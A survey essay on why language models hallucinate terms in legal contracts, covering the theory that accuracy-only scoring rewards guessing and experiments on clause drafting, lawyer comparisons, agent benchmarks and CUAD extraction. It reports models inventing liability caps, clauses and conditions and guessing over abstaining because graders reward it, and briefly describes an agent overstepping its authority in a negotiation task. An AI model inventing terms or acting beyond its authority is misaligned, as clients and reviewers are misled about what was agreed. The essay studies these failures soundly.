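Common wording helps explain which clause a model adds, but not why it adds one instead of leaving a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace the problem to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. They prove that this stage leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true.

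The proof uses the model as a fact-checker. Take a mixture of texts, half of them valid and half plausible errors, and classify a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of the mixture that the fact-checker misjudges. |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies of text above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, and |V|/|E| is small when a question has many possible wrong answers. If both terms are close to zero and the fact-checker misjudges 10% of the mixture, at least about 20% of the model's output is wrong.

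A pretrained model does well on anything that follows a pattern, such as grammar, and badly on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. In a simplified setting, its error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The layout and phrasing of a contract are patterns, but the section numbers of an obscure regulation are more like birthdays, so a draft can be well worded and still cite the wrong section.

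Models can get a fact wrong even when it is mentioned frequently. For example, they have often invented references to books and articles, although real ones are usually mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. The same could be true of case names and citations.

Later training is supposed to remove such errors, but the tests that developers use to compare models often reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Only one of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. On one set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet it was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini,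 which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and declining earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). When L is 0, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. When L is 9, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

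A drafting test could have the same flaw. If graders check only that a contract has a complete liability clause, they will give a mark for the £100,000 cap but not for a note asking the client about liability. Human ratings can also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate a model's output during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A rater who hasn't seen the deal terms cannot tell that a cap is invented.

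Training experiments support this account. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for correct answers improved its accuracy but eliminated "I don't know" responses and led to many hallucinations. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) cites earlier work in which separate rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions cut hallucination rates by 19.1%. These results come from question answering, and drafting is harder to grade because whether a clause is right can depend on the client.

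Theorists disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain when uncertain. The two positions are compatible if "I don't know" counts as a failure to match the truth but not as a hallucination. For drafting, it is enough that the model abstains when uncertain, because a blank in square brackets doesn't mislead the reader.

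### What remains if models can reason

Mik's case relies heavily on the premise that models cannot reason or understand words. She borrows a thought experiment from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps a cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to imitate their messages, but when one sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot build it because it doesn't know what the words refer to. Mik argues that a model would likewise struggle to draft a contract for shipping coconuts, because it cannot understand that they spoil.

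The premise that models only repeat familiar word sequences is wrong, because in 2026 models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and had no existing proofs to repeat. The theory of guessing does not depend on that premise either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the analysis to models that reason and search, and add that producing one word at a time is no more significant in a model than in a human speaker.

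Unlike most mathematical problems, however, a client's instructions do not contain everything needed to do the work. An experienced lawyer working only from the plant company's email would know what an excavator is and how hire contracts work, but not that the company promised a replacement machine over the phone. A model that reasons as well as the lawyer would lack the same information. Mik observes that writers leave out what they take for granted, so that someone who mentions buying groceries rarely adds that they paid. Clients do this too, and what they leave out may be a term of the deal.

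Recent models also still favour common terms. Arbel and Hoffman's main experiment used models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4. When they rewrote three contracts to favour the opposite side, the models' accuracy fell from 88% to 60%, and they describe the models as "excessively obstinate". Newer models may adapt better, but stronger reasoning alone won't remove the bias, because the usual term is often a sensible guess.

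Outdated law is the third problem that reasoning cannot solve, because a model cannot deduce which Acts Parliament passed after the model's training ended.

These arguments explain how errors can arise, but not how often a finished draft contains one. Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to a model before later training, which can greatly reduce errors. People other than the developers cannot easily count the legal rules that appear only once in the training text. Mik calls it "statistically improbable" that a generated contract will be viable from the outset, but she supplies no sample of drafts to support this.

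### Supplying the law, a template or the missing facts

Mik concedes that models could generate viable contracts if their users had unlimited time, computing power and expertise. Her practical objection is that a model reduces the time it takes to write a contract but not the time it takes to read one, and that repairing a bad draft may take longer than writing a good one.

Retrieval is the most direct remedy when a model relies on outdated law. Mik objects that the model may retrieve irrelevant passages, fail to resolve conflicts between sources, or fail to draw the right principle from them. Her best example is the Consumer Rights Act 2015, under which the fairness of a term depends partly on the circumstances when the parties agreed to it, which the text of the Act does not supply. Her other objections concern how well models use what they retrieve. That can be tested, and later experiments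 measure the effect of giving a model the text of a statute.

Retrieval can also recover facts about the deal from emails or earlier contracts, but it cannot find a decision that nobody has made. When a search fails, the model's response depends partly on its training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) argues that rewards based only on whether an answer is right or wrong fail to teach search agents when to abstain, so they may still guess when they find nothing.

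Users could instead write longer instructions. Mik objects that models may overlook material in the middle of a long input or fall back on common wording when the instructions conflict with it. Some of the studies she cites for this are from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. She also argues that describing a deal fully could take more words than the contract itself. This objection is stronger because it applies however capable the model is.

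A template helps most with getting the contract type right. If the plant company supplies its standard hire agreement, the model starts with English wording and the right terms on ownership and return. Mik asks why anyone would generate a contract when they could customise the template. That is a good question for a routine hire, but a model can also customise the template, for instance by adapting the return clause to an unusual site. Software can then mark every word that differs from the original, including any that should not have changed. The template still won't supply terms specific to this deal.

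Mik does not discuss clarifying questions, though they address the missing facts more directly than any other remedy. She comes closest when she claims that models never refuse to respond unless a safety filter blocks the request. GPT-5-mini often refuses to guess, which is evidence against this. Clarifying questions also partly address her point about long instructions, since the client has to supply only the details the draft needs.

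The model must first detect that something is missing. Kalai and colleagues tested a method in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced accuracy from 71% to 61%, but it raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52 under scoring that deducted a point for each wrong answer.

This method would work poorly for common contract terms. On two of the five contracts that every model got wrong in Arbel and Hoffman's test, all six chose the same wrong answer. A model that drafts the excavator contract twice might include a liability cap both times, so comparing the drafts would not reveal the error. Asking a second model to check the first might not help either.

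A fixed list of questions can be used even when the model does not detect its own uncertainty. For a hire, the list could cover liability, repairs, insurance and early return, and the plant company could answer it in a few minutes. A list written for hires would help little with a sale, so the first question should be who will own the excavator after the last payment.

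## Experiments in which models draft clauses and documents

Researchers measure how often models make drafting errors by setting drafting tasks and having lawyers, students or other models grade the results. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (September 2026), Narayanan and Singh asked four models for nearly 9,000 contract clauses. The graders, also models, rated fewer than a quarter of the clauses ready to use.

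### How the clause experiment worked

The four models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All are small, cheap models that a company might choose for drafting in bulk. The prompts covered 22 types of clause found in technology contracts, such as liability limits, indemnities, privacy terms and termination rights. They included contracts between businesses, with consumers and with governments.

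Each prompt targeted one of 34 failure modes, which are particular ways for a clause to go wrong. To classify the prompts, Narayanan and Singh created the CLAUSE framework, whose name comes from the six abilities it covers:

- **C**ompliance and jurisdiction
- **L**egal competence and reasoning
- **A**ccuracy and trustworthiness
- **U**nderstanding context
- **S**tructured contract handling, such as definitions, exceptions and cross-references
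- **E**thics, privacy and accountability

One prompt for every combination of clause, failure mode and setting makes 22 × 34 × 3 = 2,244 prompts, or 8,976 clauses from four models. Qwen failed to produce some of them. The paper gives the final total as 8,956 in one place and 8,869 in another, and the counts in its results table add up to the lower figure. The two totals differ by about 1%, which is too little to change the findings.

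Every prompt targets a known weakness, so the results do not measure how often these models fail at ordinary requests.

The judges scored each clause on nine dimensions, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or very likely to end in litigation). Some concern the text itself, such as coherence with the rest of the contract, clarity and formal drafting quality. Others concern the law and the deal, such as legal soundness, regulatory compliance, the allocation of risk and fit with the scenario.

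### Rating a clause by its worst defect

The final rating of a clause x is its highest severity score on any dimension d:

R(x) = max s_d(x)

A clause with eight scores of 1 and one score of 4 averages 1.33, which looks close to perfect, but it gets a 4 under the maximum-severity rule.

This suits legal drafting, where good features often cannot make up for a serious defect. If the excavator contract excludes all of the plant company's liability, including for deaths caused by its own negligence, the exclusion has no effect for those deaths under English law, even if the wording is clear and the clause fits the definitions.

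The rule also magnifies grading mistakes, because one wrong score out of nine can spoil a good clause's rating. If a judge had a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each dimension, and these mistakes were independent, about 37% of perfect clauses (1 − 0.95⁹) would be rated 3. Some of the clauses that received a 3 in the experiment may therefore be fine. Narayanan and Singh argue that an average would have rewarded fluency, but they do not report ratings based on averages, so readers cannot tell how much the rule affected the results.

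### What the ratings were

Of the 8,869 clauses, 23.9% were rated production-ready, 16.8% generally safe, 36.3% ambiguous or prone to risk, and 22.9% problematic or potentially unenforceable. The remaining seven clauses fell into the worst class. Clauses in the last two classes, scored 4 and 5, count as high-risk in the table.

| Model | Production-ready | High-risk, all settings | High-risk, business | High-risk, consumer | High-risk, government |
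|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% | 25.1% | 29.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% | 22.8% | 31.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% | 25.7% | 32.9% | 24.8% |

Consumer contracts had the worst results overall, although GPT-5.4 Nano did no worse on them than on business contracts. The paper reports that 47.9% of that model's consumer clauses were production-ready, but its other figures imply about 37%.

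Typical faults in the consumer clauses included broad disclaimers and a right for the company to change the service whenever it liked. Consumer law may override such terms, but companies often put them in their online conditions, so the models have probably seen many examples. The faults support the theory that models favour common wording over wording that suits the deal, but only weakly, because the experiment did not trace where the wording came from.

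### Coherent clauses with legal defects

The scores on separate dimensions are the most relevant to distinguishing factual hallucination from incoherence. Across the four models, architectural coherence and formal drafting quality were among the highest-scoring dimensions, while compliance and risk allocation were among the lowest. Someone who checked only whether a clause was well formed and consistent would therefore miss many of its legal problems.

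Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote readable clauses but had average severity scores of 2.53 for compliance and 2.31 for risk allocation. In one clause, the customer agreed that the provider was not responsible for "any losses arising from service usage". This wording ignores consumer protections and the legal limits on such exclusions.

The clauses had weaknesses in form as well as substance. Expressiveness, which covers clarity and precision, was among the weakest dimensions, although the paper's discussion suggests that it can stay high even when the legal content is wrong. The clauses were apparently well organised but often vague.

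The models' scores for scenario alignment were among their highest, so they usually wrote clauses that suited the parties' roles and line of business. That is mildly reassuring about the risk that a model will change the type of contract. But most single clauses don't reveal whether a contract is a hire or a sale, and the experiment did not test whole contracts.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears public procurement disputes. The models had to write a judgment, which a committee of human examiners marked. The committee thought the style and language exceptionally good, and GPT-4.1's text was almost indistinguishable from a professional's, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions.

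The Polish study found no widespread fabrication of facts, but the models often cited statutes that do not exist or applied real provisions to irrelevant points, even though they could use a legal research system. These models are now old, and a judgment relies on citations far more than a contract does. The result is still useful because it does not depend on models grading the output.

### Omissions, vagueness and inventions

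Most of the defects Narayanan and Singh describe are omissions or vague wording. A dispute clause from Qwen 3.5 Flash provided only that disputes "shall be resolved appropriately between the parties", with no procedure, court or governing law. One jurisdiction clause referred only to "applicable law", without specifying which law. A liability cap from GPT-5.4 Nano lacked the exceptions for fraud, breach of confidence and intellectual property infringement that large companies usually negotiate.

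Clauses like these can lead to expensive disputes, but few lawyers would mistake "applicable law" for a real choice.

Some of the other published examples may be inventions. Few clients would ask for a term as drastic as "User waives all legal claims permanently." But the paper lists the examples without their prompts, so readers cannot check.

The experiment's accuracy prompts, which tested for hallucinated content, outdated assumptions and unsupported legal claims, come closest to measuring hallucination. Their average risk score was 2.57, compared with 3.04 for prompts on compliance and jurisdiction. These averages combine severity scores for many kinds of defect, so they do not measure how often the models invented content.

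The grading might even reward guesses. The completeness dimension measures whether a clause has the required exceptions, notice procedures and remedies, so a draft that leaves a blank for the client to fill in might lose marks.

The models also had to return only the text of the clause, so they could not attach a question or a warning. In Lauritsen and Westermann's experiment, by contrast, the model compares a user's text with the requirements of a form, asks the user for whatever is missing and then works the answers into the text. Such a test can show whether a model detects a gap or fills it with a guess.

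### How far to trust the judges

GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as judges. Each scored a clause, then ranked the other judges' assessments without knowing which model had written them. The final scores came from the highest-ranked assessment rather than an average of all three.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite therefore evaluated its own drafts as well as those of other models. Its evaluations may have been biased towards its own drafts, but these still had the lowest share rated production-ready and the highest share rated high-risk.

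The judge models' knowledge of law is a bigger concern. A judge model that has not learned a rule cannot detect that a clause breaks it. If it favors the same common wording as the model that drafted the clause, it may also fail to flag a standard term that doesn't suit the deal. People reviewed about 10% of the outputs, chosen partly for high severity, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with the models and leaves studies of agreement between raters to future work.

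*PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks include drafting complaints and statements of defence, compared candidate judge models' scores with those of human experts. At least three experts scored each document in a sample. The drafting sample contained only 20 cases, and the judge the researchers chose was not the closest to the experts on drafting, though it did better than the other candidates on case analysis and legal consultation.

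One of the nine dimensions in Narayanan and Singh's rubric, test robustness, concerns whether the output stays stable when the prompt changes, so it seems impossible to score from a single clause. It was also among the weakest dimensions. Under the maximum-severity rule, a judge's guess about test robustness could set the rating for an otherwise sound clause.

The experiment was not tied to any one country's law. One of the problematic examples is a warranty clause under which services "are provided as-is". Two American companies can often agree to such a term, but a British trader cannot use it to avoid the duty to serve consumers with reasonable care and skill. Unless the prompt named a country, the judges had to assume one or apply a general idea of good law.

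Narayanan and Singh acknowledge several of these limits, including the lack of a single jurisdiction and the focus on lightweight models. Their percentages may not hold for the strongest models or for ordinary drafting requests. The contrast between form and substance is better supported, because the Polish examiners found a similar contrast with different models and human graders.

### How often lawyers get a draft wrong

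Lawyers' first drafts also contain errors, so models' error rates need to be compared with lawyers'. The most direct comparison is a study by the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai, reported in LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025). The group gave 30 drafting tasks, contributed by practising lawyers, to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. It counted drafts as reliable if they were factually accurate and legally adequate.

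The lawyers' drafts were reliable 56.7% of the time, and the AI tools' drafts 57% of the time on average. Individual tools ranged from 44% to 73.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, just above the best lawyer's 70%.

The top tool beat the best lawyer by one draft, with 22 reliable drafts out of 30 (73.3%) against 21 (70%). The lawyers' average is also uncertain. If each tool completed every task, the tools produced 390 of the study's 450 drafts and the lawyers produced 60. With a sample of 60, the lawyers' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 69%.

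Even at the top of that range, nearly a third of lawyers' first drafts were unreliable, so a model that makes some errors is not necessarily worse than the person it replaces. However, the lawyers wrote these drafts quickly, in nearly 13 minutes each, and in practice a lawyer or colleague would usually check such a draft before a client signed it.

Lawyers and models made different mistakes. One task required a 10% penalty clause, and every AI tool copied the figure correctly, but one lawyer wrote 9%. The same error by a model would count as a factual hallucination.

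In another task, the drafters worked from a template, a term sheet and emails. Only the human lawyer extracted the complete party details from a screenshot, and every AI draft had incomplete or inaccurate company details. The lawyers were also better at working out what the client wanted and avoiding unnecessary concessions. Tools from 2025 may have had trouble reading the screenshot, and newer models may handle it better.

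In high-risk scenarios, 83% of outputs from specialised legal tools and 55% of those from general tools included an explicit warning about legal risk, while none of the lawyers' drafts did. In one example, tools flagged that a penalty clause might be unenforceable under New York law. Such warnings matter for hallucination because a drafter who thinks an instruction is unlawful can follow it and add a warning instead of silently changing the deal. The lawyers may have been used to raising such points in conversation, so the lack of warnings in their drafts doesn't prove that they missed every risk.

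### When graders reward added detail

*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) compared five models with a lawyer who had one year's experience. Each drafted a consumer complaint for a client who had food poisoning after finding an insect in a restaurant drink. Law students rated the drafts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness, without being told that a person had written one.

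Claude 3 had the highest average ratings. The human lawyer was a close second, at around 3.9 for comprehensiveness and accuracy, while ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Llama 2 scored roughly 3.2 to 3.6. Of the raters, 61% thought a person had written Claude's draft, and 61% thought the same of the lawyer's. All the models are now old, and they were compared with only one junior lawyer.

The students' comments show how hard it is to measure invention. They praised the lawyer's complaint for details that strengthened the case, such as witness testimony, medical records and a breakdown of the damages. The instructions had asked for a complaint "as detailed as possible". Hemrajani does not report checking each detail against the instructions, so it is unclear whether the lawyer made good use of the client's facts or invented evidence that the students then rewarded.

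The accuracy ratings also recorded the students' impressions. When Hemrajani asked the same models for relevant case law, a manual check showed that every case they supplied was either made up or inapplicable. A draft can therefore get a respectable accuracy rating even when the model that produced it is unreliable on local law.

### Law students drafting with a model's help

In practice, people often draft with a model's help. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of such collaboration. According to the abstract on beSpacific, a legal research site, sixty law students each completed four tasks, including drafting a contract, with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

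*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach with two newer tools. One was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. Each of the 127 participants did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine.

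LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both tools improved the quality of the work in four of the six tasks, but the contract task, a non-disclosure agreement, was not one of them. This may be because non-disclosure agreements are highly standardised and leave little room for improvement. One agreement is too little evidence to conclude that AI helps less with contracts than with litigation documents.

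The tools mainly improved clarity, organisation and professionalism, while evidence that they improved accuracy was mixed. The exception was a task in which students analysed a single supplied document, a complaint. On that task o1-preview improved accuracy, perhaps because the model was given the relevant text and didn't need to recall it from training.

The researchers found 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview and 3 in the work done with Vincent. If every student finished every task, students used each tool for about 254 pieces of work, which gives roughly one hallucination per 23 pieces with o1-preview and one per 85 with Vincent. Vincent's total was no higher than the total for students working without AI, which suggests that people make some of these errors unaided.

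These rates are for students' finished work, and students could have removed other hallucinations before submitting it. The rates also cover all six tasks, so they do not show how many errors were in the non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI and vLex, which owns Vincent, gave participants free access but did not fund the trial.

### Results for frontier models in 2026

Researchers have tested stronger models mainly on longer assignments that include research and analysis as well as drafting. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. An agent receives a file of client documents and must produce finished legal work, which graders check against criteria written by experts. The agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion.

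Like the maximum-severity rule, this all-pass standard means that one failure outweighs any number of successes. It also makes low scores hard to interpret, because a model that met each of 50 independent criteria 95% of the time would pass only about 8% of tasks.

*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%. The criteria cover facts, conclusions, citations, structure and analysis, so a model might fail a task because of an invented term, a missing term or an incomplete argument.

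Agents that checked a draft and then revised it had pass rates 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while those that drafted without later review had rates 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that pass rates were below 8%. But they are correlations, and stronger models may be more likely to review their work.

Later models have done better on some versions of the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 passed 14.2% of tasks when Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, launched its own version. Vals AI (2026), another testing firm, scored the newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% in November 2026. The two firms test and grade differently, so the lower score does not mean the newer model is worse.

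Artificial Analysis now also counts material hallucinations and gives a score of zero to any task that contains one. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.03 per task, or about three hallucinations per hundred tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol and a legal version of Astra have the same rounded rate.

If the best models still fail most tasks under the all-pass standard, hallucinations can explain only a small part of their failures, and missing or inadequate work would explain most of them. This matches the clauses from lightweight models, where most of the faults were omissions and vagueness. But the figure of 0.03 covers many kinds of legal work, so it can't be used to estimate how often Astra adds an unagreed term to a contract.

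Harvey has since designed tasks that come closer to that question. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, June 2026) introduces 500 tasks in drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts but reports no results. The agent receives the current contract along with material such as earlier versions, emails that record concessions, and a playbook of terms the company will accept.

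In one task, the other side has returned a services agreement with a new 50% early-termination fee, a change of governing law and several other edits. The agent must decide which changes to accept, reject or negotiate, and which to refer to a person because they exceed its authority. The graders check for edits the agent should not have made and edits it missed. An agent that settles the governing law on its own would fail even if it drafted the clause without errors.

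## Experiments that check model output against an existing contract

Drafting experiments rarely come with a complete record of what the parties agreed, so graders often can't tell an invented term from a sensible addition. Some researchers avoid this problem by giving a model a finished contract and asking it which terms the contract contains. Anyone with the document can then check the answer.

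### The contract as an answer key

This task is called extraction. Many experiments use the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), a collection of 510 commercial contracts. Legal experts searched each contract for 41 types of clause, such as liability caps, insurance duties and governing law, and marked the passages they found. If they marked nothing for a type, the correct answer is that the contract has no such clause.

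These empty answers make it possible to count a model's inventions. In *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, Tekin (2026) found that 2,938 of the 4,182 questions in CUAD's test set, which covers 102 contracts, have empty answers.

The largest experiment of this kind is *LegalHalluLens*, published in June 2026. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on all 510 contracts. The prompt told each model to use only the contract's text and to mark any missing clause type as absent. Each model processed every contract three times, which produced 249,252 answers, not counting a few failed requests. The three runs gave almost identical results, so the second and third add little evidence to the first.

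### Clauses that were not there

The false-acceptance rate is the share of absent clauses that a model reports as present:

false-acceptance rate = FP / (FP + TN)

FP (false positives) is the number of absent clauses that the model marked as present, and TN (true negatives) is the number it correctly marked as absent. If a contract lacks 30 of the 41 clause types and the model marks three of those 30 as present, the rate is 10%.

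| Model | Absent clauses reported as present | Present clauses missed | Found clauses with wrong content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.4% | 10.8% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 18.0% | 56.5% |

The paper's accuracy figures imply that an average contract lacks about 28 of the 41 clause types. Llama therefore reported about two clauses per contract that the contract did not contain, and Gemini reported about five.

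Some of these false positives were real clauses that the model had misclassified. For example, a contract may exclude liability for lost profits without capping liability for anything else. If a model files that exclusion under "Cap on Liability", the error counts the same as inventing a $5 million cap. The researchers warned the models about this confusion in the prompt, which suggests that they expected it. The paper does not report how many false positives were misclassified clauses and how many had no basis in the contract.

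A model can also have a low false-acceptance rate because it reports very little. Llama had the lowest rate and the highest overall accuracy, but of the clauses about amounts and limits, it missed 52.8% and correctly reported fewer than one in eight. A company that used it to look for liability caps would miss many of them, though it would get few false alarms.

Tekin's experiment shows the opposite trade-off. He tested a version of RoBERTa, an older type of model that marks passages rather than writing answers, and set it to find 90% of the relevant passages where possible. It found 82.2% of them, but it also returned text for 45.4% of the questions for which the contract had no relevant passage. For six clause types, including minimum purchase commitments, it returned text for every contract that lacked the clause.

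Rates for individual clause types are less certain than the overall rates, because some clauses are rare and others are nearly universal. Only nine of the 41 types were present in at least 30 of Tekin's 102 contracts and absent from at least 30. Just one contract had a clause placing software source code in escrow (leaving a copy with a third party). *LegalHalluLens* used five times as many contracts, which reduces but does not remove this problem.

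### Wrong details in real clauses

When a model found a clause that was in the contract, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared its answer with the passage the experts had marked. Gemini had to reject the answer if any amount, date, duty, exception or condition differed. For example, an answer that included a hirer's duty to pay for repairs but left out an exception for fair wear and tear would fail.

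By this standard, between 50.9% and 56.5% of the clauses that the models found had wrong content. The rate depended heavily on the kind of clause:

- 67% to 74% for numeric clauses, such as liability caps and minimum purchases
- 65% to 74% for obligations and entitlements, such as exclusivity and audit rights
- 36% to 47% for the document's name, the parties and the governing law
- 29% to 35% for dates and periods

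An obligation has more parts to get wrong than an expiry date, which is usually a single value. An obligation may depend on a trigger, apply only in one region and have three exceptions.

*LegalHalluLens* attributes the numeric errors to common values, such as a $5 million cap, overriding the instructions. The published results only weakly support this explanation. The instructions define which clauses count as caps, so they mainly concern finding the right clause rather than copying its figure. The judge also labelled 62% to 71% of all content errors as errors of scope, which roughly means that the answer covered the wrong part or extent of the clause. For GPT-5.2 and Qwen, wrong numbers, dates and duties together make up at most about 12% of content errors, though the share may be higher among numeric clauses.

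Some of the scope errors may not be errors. The judge's prompt included the model's answer and the experts' passage, but not the contract. The models were told to return every relevant passage, including exceptions and cross-references, while an expert may have marked only the main sentence. If a model copied both the main sentence and an exception from the next page, the judge could fail it for adding a condition.

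Nobody checked the judge's labels against a lawyer's. The content error rates therefore measure how often one model judged an output to disagree with CUAD's marked passages, and a lawyer might find far fewer real mistakes. The difference between obligations and dates is more reliable because it appeared in all four models, although a model and an expert are also more likely to disagree about where the relevant passage ends when a clause is longer.

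### Added and missing conditions

GPT-5.2 and Qwen had almost the same content error rate, 51.8% and 52.1%, but they tended to make opposite mistakes. *LegalHalluLens* measures this with the Risk Direction Index:

RDI = (percentage of added conditions − percentage of missing conditions) / 100

Both percentages are shares of the answers the judge marked as wrong. A positive index means the model more often added a condition, and a negative index means it more often left one out.

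Of GPT-5.2's wrong answers, 21.0% added a condition. Its index, the share that added a condition minus the share that lacked one, was +0.161, which implies that about 4.9% lacked one. Of Qwen's wrong answers, 23.7% lacked a condition and about 3.5% added one, for an index of −0.202. For every thousand clauses it found, GPT-5.2 would add a condition to about 109 and drop one from about 25, while Qwen would add one to about 18 and drop one from about 123. Llama also tended to leave conditions out (−0.190), and Gemini was close to balanced (−0.024).

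*LegalHalluLens* illustrates the two directions of error, adding content and omitting it, with an invented liability cap and a non-compete clause that loses the words "within 50 miles". If the parties believe the invented cap is real, the supplier may buy too little insurance and the customer may settle a large claim for too little.

The non-compete clause stops a former employee from working for a rival within 50 miles. If a summary omits the distance, the employee may turn down a job 200 miles away that the contract allows. If a draft omits it, the ban has no geographical limit, and a court may refuse to enforce the ban, leaving the employer without the protection it negotiated.

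The paper suggests that GPT-5.2's tendency is safer where a missed duty creates liability, because reviewers can see an addition and reject it. This is true only if they compare the addition with the contract, since an invented cap looks like any other cap. An omission is harder to catch because the reviewer has to know what should have been there.

The direction of the index also doesn't show which party gains from an error. Adding an exception to a repair duty helps the hirer, while adding a deadline to it helps the owner. A company comparing two models would need to examine the errors themselves and consider how they affect its side of the contract.

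The index has two other weaknesses. It falls to zero whenever additions and omissions are equally common, so a model that rarely makes either mistake can have the same score as one that often makes both. It also excludes whole clauses that a model invents or misses, so the invented cap strictly belongs in the false-acceptance rate instead. Gemini's index is nearly zero, but the model reported 19.1% of absent clauses as present and missed only 4.5% of present ones, so it clearly over-reported whole clauses.

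The limited evidence available to the judge also affects this comparison. If GPT-5.2 quoted more of each contract than the other models did, some of its "added" conditions may be real terms that the experts did not mark. Qwen's omissions are less doubtful because the missing condition does appear in the experts' passage. The difference between the two models is large and probably real, but it may partly reflect how much text each returns.

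### A debate between copies of one model

The second experiment in *LegalHalluLens* tested whether further checking removes these errors. It used Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, on 120 of the contracts. After Gemma had extracted the clauses, the software gave further copies of it different roles:

1. A Skeptic challenged each answer, for instance by asking whether a figure appeared word for word in the contract.
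2. A Supporter defended the answer using only quotations from the contract.
3. If the Skeptic argued that the answer concerned the wrong clause, a Re-extractor searched the contract again.
4. An Arbiter settled any disagreement that remained after two rounds.
5. A Verifier searched the contract independently.
6. A Judge made the final decision. It could add a clause only if the Verifier had found it and the debate had ended in agreement, and it could not delete a clause whose presence the Verifier had confirmed.

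False detections fell from 524 to 287, or from about 4.4 to 2.4 per contract. The share of real clauses the system missed also fell slightly, from 15.8% to 14.4%, so the drop in false detections did not come simply from reporting fewer clauses. Content errors barely changed, from 642 to 641.

A provision's existence is easier to check because a single quotation can settle it. If a model reports a liability cap, it should be able to quote the sentence that creates it. If neither the Supporter nor the Verifier can find that sentence, the cap probably does not exist.

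Checking content means comparing every condition and exception in the answer with those in the contract, including any in other clauses. A sentence from the contract about repairs can prove that a repair duty exists without proving that the answer includes every exception to it. Every role also used the same model, so a Skeptic could misread a clause in the same way as the role that first extracted it.

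The content errors may also have persisted because of how they were scored. If many of them were counted as errors because the model returned different passages from the ones the experts marked, no debate about the contract could remove them, because the contract does not show which passages the experts chose.

The experiment does not show which part of the system helped. The researchers ran it once and did not compare the system with an ordinary debate or a simple instruction to check again. The Skeptic and Supporter ended in agreement 99.94% of the time, so the independent search and the rules for adding and deleting clauses may have helped more than the argument between them.

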